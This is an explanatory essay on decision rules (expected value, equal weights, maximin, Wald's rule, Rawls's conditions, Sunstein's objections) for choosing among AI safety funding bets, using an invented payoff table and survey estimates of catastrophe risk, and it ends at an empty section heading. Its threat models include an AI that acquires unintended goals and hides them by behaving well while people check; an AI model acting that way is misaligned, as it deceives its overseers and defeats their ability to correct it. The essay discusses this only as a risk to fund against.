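# Expected value, maximin and minimax regret as rules for choosing AI safety bets

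## Threat models, safety bets and what a decision rule does

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People in the field disagree about how such a catastrophe would happen, which makes it hard to decide what to fund. Suppose a funder can pay for one large programme. The funder could support research on detecting goals that an AI hides, work to find and fix observable faults, security and incident response, or laws and institutions that keep people in charge. Each programme would do the most good under a different account of the danger, and the funder does not know which account is correct. Governments face much the same problem when they decide where to place technical staff, as do regulators when they decide what to require of AI developers.

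A *threat model* is an account of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Under hidden misalignment, an AI acquires goals that its developers did not intend and conceals them by behaving well while people are checking. Under visible failures, tests and incidents reveal the dangerous faults, and catastrophe follows if nobody repairs them in time. Under gradual loss of human influence, people hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back, even if no system malfunctions.

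A *bet* is a research agenda or policy that someone could back. Its *payoff* under a threat model is how good the result would be if someone backed it and that threat model were true. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in hidden misalignment thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this threat model is true. A *decision rule* is a procedure for choosing a bet based on payoffs and sometimes credences.

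A funder can compare safety bets without first deciding which threat model is true. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that a decision maker can keep all the theories that fit the evidence equally well and compare policies across them. He criticises the common practice in science of picking one of these theories, sometimes because it is the simplest, and ignoring the rest. His examples are medical treatment and climate policy, but the argument also applies to AI safety funding. Some uncertainty also cannot be reduced by collecting more data of the same kind, which econometricians call an identification problem. For example, an AI that hides its goals and an AI with nothing to hide could produce identical results on ordinary tests, and running more of those tests would not tell them apart. Better evidence may come, but the funder has to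 spend the money before then.

### The four bets

Luce and Raiffa's 1957 chapter, *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, gives the standard form of the problem. Someone must choose one act from a list, and how desirable each act is depends on which "state of nature" holds. In this report, the acts are bets, the states are threat models, and the payoffs are percentage chances of avoiding catastrophe.

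| Bet | Hidden misalignment | Visible failures | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detecting hidden goals | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| B: finding and fixing visible failures | 20 | 95 | 50 |
| C: security and incident response | 30 | 80 | 60 |
| D: institutions that keep people in charge | 20 | 65 | 80 |

The numbers are invented, with wide gaps to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. No real grant would plausibly change the chance of catastrophe by tens of percentage points. The 95 in the row for B means that if the funder backs B and visible failures is the true threat model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95 percent. If hidden misalignment is the true threat model, backing B gives only a 20 percent chance, because a programme that repairs observable faults has little to work on when an AI hides them.

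This single scale treats all catastrophes as equally bad and all escapes from catastrophe as equally good, which people dispute. Someone who thinks a slow slide into irrelevance is less terrible than extinction would want different numbers in the last column, and would therefore disagree with other funders about payoffs before anyone applied a decision rule.

### Dominance, and why it does not settle the choice

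A bet is *dominated* when another does at least as well under every threat model and better under at least one. Suppose a fifth bet, E, has payoffs of 20, 60 and 50. B equals it in the first and third columns and beats it by 35 points in the second, so nobody who accepts the table has a reason to choose E, whatever they believe about the threat models. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report a near-consensus among researchers that decision makers should discard dominated options, provided that identifying them takes no time or resources.

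Dominance eliminates none of the four real candidates. A has the highest payoff under hidden misalignment, B under visible failures and D under gradual loss of human influence, and no other bet can dominate one that is strictly best under some threat model. C is not the best under any threat model, so it needs to be compared with each rival. It beats A by 20 points under visible failures and both B and D by 10 points under hidden misalignment, so none of them dominates it.

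No split of the money among A, B and D dominates C either, assuming a split earns the weighted average of their payoffs. To match C's 30 under hidden misalignment, the funder has to put at least half the money into A, since B and D score only 20 there. Under visible failures, the best such split is half in A and half in B, which scores (60 + 95) / 2 = 77.5, below C's 80. Putting more than half into A lowers the score further.

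All of this depends on which columns the table includes. Without gradual loss of human influence, D has 20 and 65 against C's 30 and 80, so C dominates D. Removing hidden misalignment instead leaves A dominated by all three other options. Without visible failures, both C and D dominate B. Dominitz and Manski point out more generally that people wrongly discard options when their list of states is unrealistically narrow, and keep options they should discard when it is too wide. They add that abstract decision theory leaves the choice of states to the decision maker.

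Much of the argument in AI safety is about whether a threat model belongs on the list at all. A researcher who regards deceptive AI as a fantasy can dismiss research on hidden goals without choosing any decision rule, and a colleague who is just as sure that deception is the only real danger can dismiss everything else. Dominitz and Manski call such conflicting certainties, none with a credible foundation, "dueling certitudes." A decision rule can't help either researcher, because each has only one column left, but it can help someone who grants that all three threat models are possible.

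That person needs a decision rule because dominance did not settle the choice. Each bet has three payoffs, and the usual approach is to reduce them to a single figure and pick the bet with the best one. Some rules do this by weighting the columns with credences, and others use the payoffs alone. A third kind of rule can leave several bets permissible instead of selecting one. Two funders could agree on every payoff and credence and still back different bets because they reduce the rows differently. On Dominitz and Manski's account, there are several reasonable ways to make this choice but no uniquely best one, and decision theory does not rank the standard rules by how intelligent it is to follow them.

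### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Whether a rule should use credences depends partly on how good the credences are. The economist Frank Knight drew the best-known distinction of this kind in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He complained that people used the word "risk" both for "a quantity susceptible of measurement" and for something that can't be measured, so he kept "risk" for the first and called the second "uncertainty". An insurer with decades of records on house fires deals in risk, but the funder has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to count how many began with hidden goals.

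Luce and Raiffa turned this into a scheme of three cases, recounted in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022). Under certainty, each act leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each act has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or meaningless.

The third case is broad. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013), in *Deep Uncertainty*, divide the range between complete certainty and total ignorance into five levels. At Level 1, people admit that they are not quite sure but do not measure their uncertainty. At Level 2, they can describe it statistically, and a funder could attach a defensible probability to each threat model. At Level 3, the funder could rank the threat models by likelihood, saying for instance that visible failures are more likely than hidden misalignment, but could not say by how much. At Level 4, the funder can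 list the possibilities but not rank them. At Level 5, people cannot even list the possibilities and know only that they do not know.

*Deep uncertainty*, in the sense that fits the table, means that people can list the possibilities but cannot defend or agree on probabilities for them, which is close to Level 4. Mogensen and Thorstad note that specialists have no agreed taxonomy, and that the encyclopedia entry by Walker and colleagues extends the term to Level 5. They also suggest an extra level, one step more uncertain than ordinary risk, for people who can defend a set of probabilities but no single one.

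Walker and colleagues give two distinct reasons why someone might end up at Level 4. The first is that nobody understands the mechanism well enough to say which future is likelier. The second is that the people making the decision cannot agree. For example, the five members of a grant committee may each hold firm credences, with no two sets alike. No member would call the problem deeply uncertain, but the committee has no shared credences to use. An argument that each member ought to form credences would not give the committee a shared set.

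*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty more widely, to include cases where experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. Real disputes about AI involve all three. The running table fixes the first and third by stipulating the payoffs and the scale, so any remaining difference between two funders must come from their credences or their rules.

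### Two layers of uncertainty

Even someone who knew the true threat model would not know the outcome. If hidden misalignment is true and the funder backs A, the chance of catastrophe is still 60%. The table therefore contains two kinds of uncertainty. One is about the outcome within each cell, where everyone takes the probability of catastrophe as known. The other is about which column is correct. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) makes the same distinction, between uncertainty about states within a model and uncertainty about which model is correct.

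In Knight's terms, the layer inside the cells is risk, and 40 means a 40 percent chance under every rule. The rules differ in how they handle the layer between columns. One response is to assign subjective probabilities to the models too, and Marinacci discusses criteria of that kind. The other is to hold that a hunch about which theory of AI catastrophe is true should not be treated like a known chance, and to choose by some feature of the payoffs that needs no such probabilities.

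The clean split between columns and cells overstates how much is known about the payoffs in the cells. Nobody can measure how much a programme on hidden goals would reduce the chance of catastrophe if AIs did hide their goals, and two experts who shared a threat model could easily write 25 and 55 where the table has 40. Fixing the payoffs by assumption leaves out this uncertainty. That makes the effect of the rules easier to see, but it also makes the problem easier than the one real funders face.

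Bosetti, Liu and their co-authors add a third layer, the possibility that the correct model is missing from the set under consideration. For the funder, this would be a route to catastrophe that nobody has written down. The table has no column for it, so a rule that uses only the listed columns can't take it into account.

That gap is one consequence of reading the table as though exactly one of the three threat models were true. None of them may be true, because no catastrophe is coming. Leaving that case out of the table matters little, since every bet would score 100 in it and the extra column would not distinguish between them.

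It is harder to deal with two threat models being true together. An AI could hide its goals in a society that was also handing its decisions over to machines. If both held, and escaping one danger did not affect the chance of escaping the other, the chances would multiply: 18 percent for A (0.40 × 0.45), 10 for B, 18 for C and 16 for D. C, which is second-best under either threat model alone, would tie for first. If the dangers made each other worse, the true figures would differ again, and we could not tell from the three columns by how much. A full treatment would need a column for every combination, eight in all counting the one where no threat model is true. Some analysts go much further and test policies against thousands of simulated futures. Each added column needs its own payoffs, and those for combinations would be harder to estimate than those for single threat models.

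## Expected value with a single set of credences

The *expected value* of a bet is its average payoff, with each threat model weighted by one's credence in it. Write p(t) for the credence in threat model t, and u(b, t) for the payoff of bet b if t is true. Then:

EV(b) = Σ p(t) × u(b, t), summed over all the threat models t

The credences must add up to 1, and the rule is to choose the bet with the highest expected value. Suppose the funder has a credence of 0.2 in hidden misalignment, 0.5 in visible failures and 0.3 in gradual loss of human influence. Multiplying each payoff by the credence for its column gives these figures:

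| Bet | Hidden misalignment (0.2) | Visible failures (0.5) | Gradual loss of human influence (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: detecting hidden goals | 8 | 30 | 13.5 | 51.5 |
| B: finding and fixing visible failures | 4 | 47.5 | 15 | 66.5 |
| C: security and incident response | 6 | 40 | 18 | 64 |
| D: institutions that keep people in charge | 4 | 32.5 | 24 | 60.5 |

B has the highest expected value, 2.5 points above C, and most of its score comes from the visible failures column. A ranks last because it does best under the threat model that this funder thinks least likely.

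Every payoff in the table is a chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the weighted average is the funder's overall probability of avoiding it. A funder who backed C would lower that probability from 66.5 to 64 percent by their own figures. They could defend the choice only by giving up the credences, or by treating uncertainty about which column applies as worse than the known chances inside the cells, which is a form of risk aversion.

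### The case for the rule

The oldest argument for expected value is about long-run averages. Someone who maximises expected value in each of many independent choices of similar size will almost certainly end up with a higher total than someone who follows another rule. This is why an insurer that covers many houses can ignore what happens to any one of them.

The argument is weak for AI safety bets because their results are not independent. If a funder makes a hundred small grants to programmes like B and hidden misalignment turns out to be real, all hundred will have targeted the wrong problem. The chance of avoiding catastrophe will be 95, 50 or 20 percent, and more grants like these will not bring it closer to the expected value of 66.5. A defender can answer that the funder makes many other decisions, most of them unrelated to AI, but none of those would make up for a permanent catastrophe.

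A stronger argument comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) does not depend on repetition. Savage began with a person's preferences between acts, each of which leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world. He then listed conditions that he thought rational preferences would meet. One is that the person can rank any two acts and does so consistently, so someone who prefers B to C and C to D also prefers B to D. Another is the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect which act the person prefers. A further condition requires the states to be finely divisible, so that the person's preferences can determine exact probabilities.

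B and D both score 20 under hidden misalignment, so the sure-thing principle implies that the funder's ranking of them should stay the same if both scored 90 there instead. Ranking by expected value satisfies the principle, because B's expected value is 6 points higher than D's whatever the shared score is. A funder who cares most about the worst result might violate it. The two bets have equally bad worst results when the shared score is 20, but if it were 90, B's worst result would be 50 and D's would be 65, so this funder would then favour D.

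Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all his conditions chooses as if they were maximizing expected value, using a single set of probabilities and a single scale of value. Economists call this scale *utility*, and it need not match the units in which the payoffs are given.

The theorem does not prove that a rational person must accept the conditions, and critics have attacked the sure-thing principle in particular. The theorem also puts almost no limit on the probabilities. One funder could have a credence of 0.99 in hidden misalignment and another 0.01, and both could satisfy every condition while backing different bets. Savage derived the probabilities from preferences the person already has, which is little help to a funder still deciding which bet to prefer.

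Savage limited the theory to what he called "small worlds", problems in which a person can survey all the relevant states and outcomes. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces a series of reports on how to divide charitable money between causes, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The student has a fair idea of the chances of passing and what a pass is worth, and need not consider how studying might affect the odds of nuclear war. The long-run effects of work on existential risk are much harder to survey.

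Expected value also uses everything the funder knows about which threat models are likely. If researchers caught several advanced models concealing their goals, the funder could raise its credence in hidden misalignment, and A would move up the ranking. A rule that uses only payoffs would give the same answer before and after the discovery. It would also give the same answer whether hidden misalignment had a credence of 0.2 or 0.00001, which many people find hard to accept. But using credences is an advantage only if they reflect evidence.

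### Where the credences come from

A funder might start by asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, or "P(doom)" in the field's slang, but their estimates vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes as 99 percent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner.

The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the fourth round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the group analyzed 1,580 responses. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or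 a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers in all, 51 percent of researchers put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

The previous round, in 2023, produced a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 answers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no time limit. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organisers had also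 changed the wording and the answer format.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are less worried than the researchers. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), their mean estimate as of March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The paper also cites figures of about 10 to 25 percent from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who were all still developing AI at full speed when it was written. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10 percent or more. The interviewers found their subjects through their own contacts, so these figures show a range of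 opinion but can't replace a survey.

None of these numbers deserves much weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that changing the wording can change the answers a lot. Portfolio gives an example from the AI Impacts survey. Researchers put a 50 percent chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions came from the perspective of people who already fear existential risk. The survey's lead author argues in AI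 Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* suggests that experts' estimates of P(doom) vary partly because many who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. That might justify giving more weight to the estimates of people who know the arguments. But people who find the arguments alarming are also more likely to study them, so this weighting could bias the result toward higher estimates.

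For choosing among the four bets, the overall probability of catastrophe matters less than how it divides among the threat models. Suppose the funder has a 90 percent credence that no catastrophe is coming, and divides the other 10 percent among the three threat models in the original proportions. Every bet scores 100 in the harmless case, so B's expected value becomes 96.65 and C's 96.4. The gap shrinks to a quarter of a point, but the order of the bets stays the same. The overall probability matters a great deal to someone comparing AI safety with malaria prevention.

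There is far less evidence on that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. It reports a Delphi study, a survey run in several rounds, with 272 experts in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists estimates of 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons, and 18 percent for concentration of power.

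The funder can't simply copy these into the table. If 18 risks each have a probability above 10 percent, the total is more than 180 percent, so the risks must overlap. The study also counted outcomes much less severe than extinction as catastrophes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *The Economics of p(doom)* builds its overall estimate from four component probabilities, but it reports no known expert estimates for them and uses rough guesses instead.

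Credences about one threat model may also depend on how fast AI develops. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's largest democracies will also become authoritarian. A funder weighing D would therefore need a view on the pace of AI progress as well as on how institutions fail.

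Defenders of expected value reply that the funder has to choose anyway, and that choosing involves a judgement whether or not the funder writes down credences. On the figures in the table, C has a higher expected value than B exactly when the credence in visible failures is below 0.4. A funder who picks C without stating a credence is acting as if their credence were below 0.4, but colleagues can't challenge that figure because it hasn't been stated.

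This is a good reason to state one's credences, but it does not make them trustworthy. Manski warns of "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. A credence of 0.5 in visible failures could easily fit that description. Pooling expert estimates does not remove the problem, because someone has to decide how to pool them, and in the AI Impacts survey the mean is nearly twice the median. As a partial remedy, Rethink Priorities suggests repeating the calculation with high and low estimates to see whether the best option changes. If it does not, the funder does not need to worry about the exact number.

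### Equal weights and the splitting problem

A funder with no evidence about which threat model is true might apply the *principle of insufficient reason*, the rule of treating possibilities as equally likely when you have no reason to think one more likely than another. With a credence of one third in each threat model, C has the highest expected value, 56.7, followed by B and D at 55 each.

But the result depends on how the funder divides up the possibilities. Visible failures could reasonably count as two threat models, one in which tests reveal the faults before release and one in which incidents reveal them afterwards. If the payoffs are the same in both, and each of the four threat models now gets a credence of one quarter, B has the higher expected value, 65 to 62.5. The funder could just as well split one of the other threat models in two.

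| Bet | Three equal threat models | Visible failures split | Gradual loss split | Hidden misalignment split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.3 | 51.25 | 47.5 | 46.25 |
| B | 55 | 65 | 53.75 | 46.25 |
| C | 56.7 | 62.5 | 57.5 | 50 |
| D | 55 | 57.5 | 61.25 | 46.25 |

Three of the four bets can come out best, even though the funder knows the same things about AI in every column. The same would happen on a larger scale if a funder gave equal weight to each of the 24 risks in the Delphi study. Whoever drew up the list would decide much of the funding by choosing how many entries to give each kind of danger.

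Defenders of expected value can answer that this is a problem for equal weights rather than for their rule. If the funder's credence in visible failures is 0.5, splitting that threat model in two also splits the credence, perhaps into 0.25 and 0.25, and B still scores 66.5. This answer seems right. Defenders of equal weights usually restrict them to cases with some symmetry, such as the six faces of a die. Threat models have no such symmetry, so under this restriction a funder who lacks evidence still lacks credences.

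### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Under expected value, a chance a thousand times smaller is just as good if the payoff is a thousand times larger. Rethink Priorities illustrates a consequence of this with *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger who claims magical powers offers you an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet today. You think the claim is almost certainly false, but if the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

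This can't happen in the running table, because no payoff is above 100. A fourth threat model with a credence of one in a million could change the gap between two bets by at most about 0.0001 points. If the funder measured payoffs in lives, including those of future generations, there would be no ceiling. Without a ceiling, C would overtake B if it did about 2.5 million points better than B under the fourth threat model.

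Real arguments about extinction often use the larger scale. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. If the funder counts only the eight billion or so people alive today, the grant saves 0.8 lives on average. If the funder also counts ten thousand trillion possible future people, it saves a million. Nobody can tell whether a grant lowers the chance by one in ten billion or one in ten trillion, yet the second figure would cut the million to a thousand. The result is most sensitive to the numbers for which the funder has the least evidence.

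One reply is to put an upper limit on utility, so that a vast enough future is hardly better than a very large one. The economist Peter Fishburn later showed that Savage's full set of conditions implies such a limit, so Savage's theorem does not support unlimited stakes. It is hard to decide where the limit should go, because someone close to it would give up almost nothing to save another billion lives.

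Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which departs from expected value. Defenders of expected value object that this brings back the splitting problem. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. A funder would then consider a danger with a probability of one in 100,000, but could ignore the same danger after dividing it into twenty versions with a probability of one in two million each.

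Defenders also point out that the probability of AI catastrophe does not look tiny. A median estimate of 10 percent is far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and a large programme might reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today. This answers the objection better for AI safety as a whole than for a single small grant, whose chance of making the difference could still be minute.

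### Expected value in practice

Rethink Priorities has applied the rule in a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which covers causes such as global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction. Users enter a range of possible values for each uncertain quantity, and the model returns a range of results. It compares AI safety with other causes and does not compare agendas within AI safety, but the steps for doing so would be the same.

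In a related report, Rethink Priorities found that if only benefits to the next few generations count, plausible work on existential risk is competitive with work on animal welfare and probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health programmes. When its researchers included the long-run future, the work had astronomical value under only a few of the assumptions they tried. They also note that AI alignment is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon. A funder comparing agendas would face the same problem, since institutions that keep people in charge are worth less if an AI with hidden goals takes over first.

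Researchers often reason this way without doing the full calculation. Some alignment researchers favour problems of middling difficulty, where extra work is most likely to change the outcome. Analysts have also estimated the expected value of a pause in AI development. According to SMARTmania, Nanda said in an interview that he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risk.

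## Maximin: choosing by the worst case

A funder who distrusts every available credence can instead use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the bet whose worst payoff is highest. To apply it, the funder finds the lowest number in each row of the table and picks the row where that number is largest.

| Bet | Worst payoff | Threat model that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| A: detecting hidden goals | 40 | Hidden misalignment |
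| B: finding and fixing visible failures | 20 | Hidden misalignment |
| C: security and incident response | 30 | Hidden misalignment |
| D: institutions that keep people in charge | 20 | Hidden misalignment |

A is the maximin choice, although it came last under expected value with credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A funder who backs A has at least a 40 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe whichever of the three threat models is true, and no other bet guarantees more than 30 percent. Someone who trusted those credences would object that choosing A over B lowers the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe from 66.5 to 51.5 percent, but this objection doesn't apply to a maximin funder, who does not trust the credences.

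Maximin avoids the splitting problem that equal weights have. If the funder divides visible failures into two threat models with the same payoffs, the lowest payoff in each row stays the same. But maximin uses only that lowest payoff and ignores the rest of the table. Every bet does worst under hidden misalignment, so B's payoff under visible failures could be anything from 20 to 100 without affecting the choice.

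### Wald's rule

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald stated the rule in terms of losses, with the aim of minimizing the largest expected loss. If the loss is the chance of catastrophe, the largest losses are 60 for A, 80 for B, 70 for C and 80 for D, so the rule again picks A. Wald thought the rule reasonable in general for an experimenter who has no prior probabilities over the possible truths or does not know them. He had introduced the idea before the Second World War, and an account of his work from the University of St Andrews notes some disagreement over how much John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games influenced it.

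Wald compared the problem to a game in which the experimenter chooses a procedure and Nature chooses the truth. Guarding against the worst case makes sense for someone who expects Nature to choose the most damaging truth, but Nature has no motive to do so. In hidden misalignment, an AI does act as an opponent by deceiving its developers, but it doesn't decide whether hidden misalignment is the true threat model. Some alignment researchers assume the worst about an AI when they design their methods, but that research practice doesn't determine how a funder should divide money among threat models.

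Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, his rule gives the same answer as expected value with one set of credences. He called them "least favorable" because they make the best achievable expected value as low as possible. In the table, the least favorable credences assign all the probability to hidden misalignment, where no bet scores above 40. Moving any probability to another column would raise A's expected value above 40.

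The maximin funder therefore backs the same bet as someone who is certain that AI will hide its goals. A can have the highest expected value without that certainty, but only if the credence in hidden misalignment is above about 64 percent, assuming the other two threat models keep their original proportions of five to three. The funder can reply that they hold no such belief and only want a guarantee. A colleague who considers 64 percent far too high will still want to know why the guarantee justifies giving up expected value.

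### When every bet can end in catastrophe

The payoffs compared so far are chances of avoiding catastrophe. If the funder applied maximin to final outcomes instead, all four bets would tie. No payoff in the table is 100, so each bet might still end in catastrophe, which is the worst final outcome for all of them.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against using maximin for existential risk. Humanity cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so the worst case for every action includes extinction. Maximin would therefore favour whichever action brings the most benefit if extinction is coming, and Bostrom concluded that it would have us all "partying as if there were no tomorrow". He proposed maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome instead. For a funder with credences, that means ranking the four bets by expected value.

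A future full of lasting suffering could be worse than extinction. If so, maximin would favour making the worst such future less bad, but it would give no credit to a bet that made that future less likely without ruling it out.

Wald's version avoids the tie because it first averages over chance to get the expected loss under each possible truth, and then takes the largest of these losses. The funder does the same by treating 40 as a 40 percent chance and assuming the worst only about which column applies.

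With the same facts about AI, a funder using maximin can choose different bets depending on what they treat as chance and what they treat as uncertainty about the threat model. Suppose hidden misalignment comes in two forms, one that detection methods usually catch and one that they usually miss, and A scores 65 against the first and 15 against the second. If the two forms are equally likely, A's average is the original 40. A funder who puts that average in a single column chooses A. If the funder gives each form its own column, and the other bets score the same against both, A's worst payoff drops to 15 and the funder chooses C, whose worst payoff is 30.

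### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known philosophical defence of maximin is also a narrow one. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He says that maximin is unsuitable as a general guide to choice under uncertainty, and gives three conditions, which he borrowed from the economist William Fellner, that make it plausible:

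1. The chooser has good reason to discount any estimates of the probabilities sharply.
2. The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that the chooser can hardly accept.

The case for the rule is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Rawls adds that scepticism about probabilities is especially reasonable when the chooser must justify a fundamental decision to other people, which would apply to a regulator more than to a private donor. Maximin as a decision rule differs from the idea that a just society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the two "very different things" and defended the idea about justice without relying on the decision rule.

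The funder plausibly meets the first condition, given how poor the available credences are. The second fails because A guarantees only a 40 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which nobody would call satisfactory, and anyone would want to raise it to 80 or 95 percent. The third holds only in part. B, C and D could all lead to an intolerable result, but so could A, with a probability of up to 60 percent. Rawls's argument relies on a safe option that secures an acceptable minimum, and no option in the table does that.

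Rawls also describes a familiar difficulty with the rule. Suppose one option yields 0 in the bad case and *n* in the good case, while another yields 1/*n* in the bad case and 1 in the good case. Maximin always selects the second, because 1/*n* is above zero. When *n* is 2, this means giving up a possible gain of 1 to secure an extra 0.5 in the bad case. When *n* is 1,000, it means giving up 999 to secure an extra 0.001. Rawls concedes that as *n* grows, following the rule eventually becomes irrational. He replies that such cases can't arise when people choose principles for a whole society, because the institutions he has in mind rule them out, but a funder has no comparable assurance about research grants.

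In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on Rawls's conditions to develop a version of the *precautionary principle*, which calls for acting against serious threats before the science is certain. Gardiner's version calls for precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) distinguishes a weak version of the principle, which says that a lack of certainty is no reason to hold back from precautions, from a strong version, which treats a lack of certainty as a reason to take them.

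Gardiner illustrates the idea with two gambles. One brings you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second looks clearly better. He thought climate change was a real case of this kind. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and on his account the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that his principle captures people's intuitions even about the environmental cases, and looks instead to the varied precautions built into navigational systems.

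### Sunstein's four objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers whether regulators should follow maximin, with artificial intelligence among his examples. His "Knightian uncertainty" is much the same as deep uncertainty. He discusses four objections to using maximin under such uncertainty, starting with the one he finds weakest.

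Some critics call the argument for maximin trivial. If a dollar would remove an unknown danger of catastrophe, nobody needs a special rule to justify spending it, and under Rawls's second condition the sacrifice is always about that small. Sunstein largely accepts this. Real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices, so a defender who wants maximin to matter has to drop the second condition and argue that the rule is right even when the sacrifice is large. It is large in the table, where A scores 35 points less than B if visible failures is true, and 35 less than D if gradual loss of human influence is true.

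Another objection, which economists raised against Rawls in the 1970s, is that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow maximin. Sunstein illustrates it with two options. The first offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The second offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. It seems absurd to choose the second, but maximin requires it because its worst outcome is slightly better.

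Sunstein replies that the example includes probabilities, while the case for maximin assumes that nobody has any. He grants that the objection can work when people know a range, such as a probability of disaster between 0.02 and 0.05 percent. His reply is sound against his own example but not against Rawls's sequence, which includes no probabilities. Giving up 999 for an extra 0.001 still looks unreasonable there.

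A more radical objection denies that this sort of uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every event. Sunstein agrees that people's choices can reveal such numbers, but argues that this doesn't mean people know the odds. His two Labradors also react to cars and strangers as if they had estimated the danger. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

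This shows that a probability inferred from someone's behaviour may have no evidence behind it. It only partly answers Savage, because his theorem never required objective probabilities. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a follower of maximin must reject at least one of its conditions. The obvious candidate is the sure-thing principle, since changing a payoff that two bets share can turn a maximin tie into a preference, as it did for B and D when their shared payoff rose from 20 to 90.

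The objection that Sunstein considers most forceful is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say that the probability of a catastrophe is between 1 and 5 percent, even if they can't be more precise. A range is enough to settle some decisions. If a technology costs $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, banning it would be a mistake, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. When the range doesn't settle the decision, the funder could use a rule for imprecise credences and calculate the lowest expected value over all the credences in the range.

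Sunstein answers that exotic cases do arise and that we face some now. He describes a range from 1 to 99 percent as close to pure uncertainty, and published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are about that far apart. But those estimates may not all be equally defensible. A funder might find both extremes badly argued and think a narrower range reasonable.

### What avoiding the worst case costs

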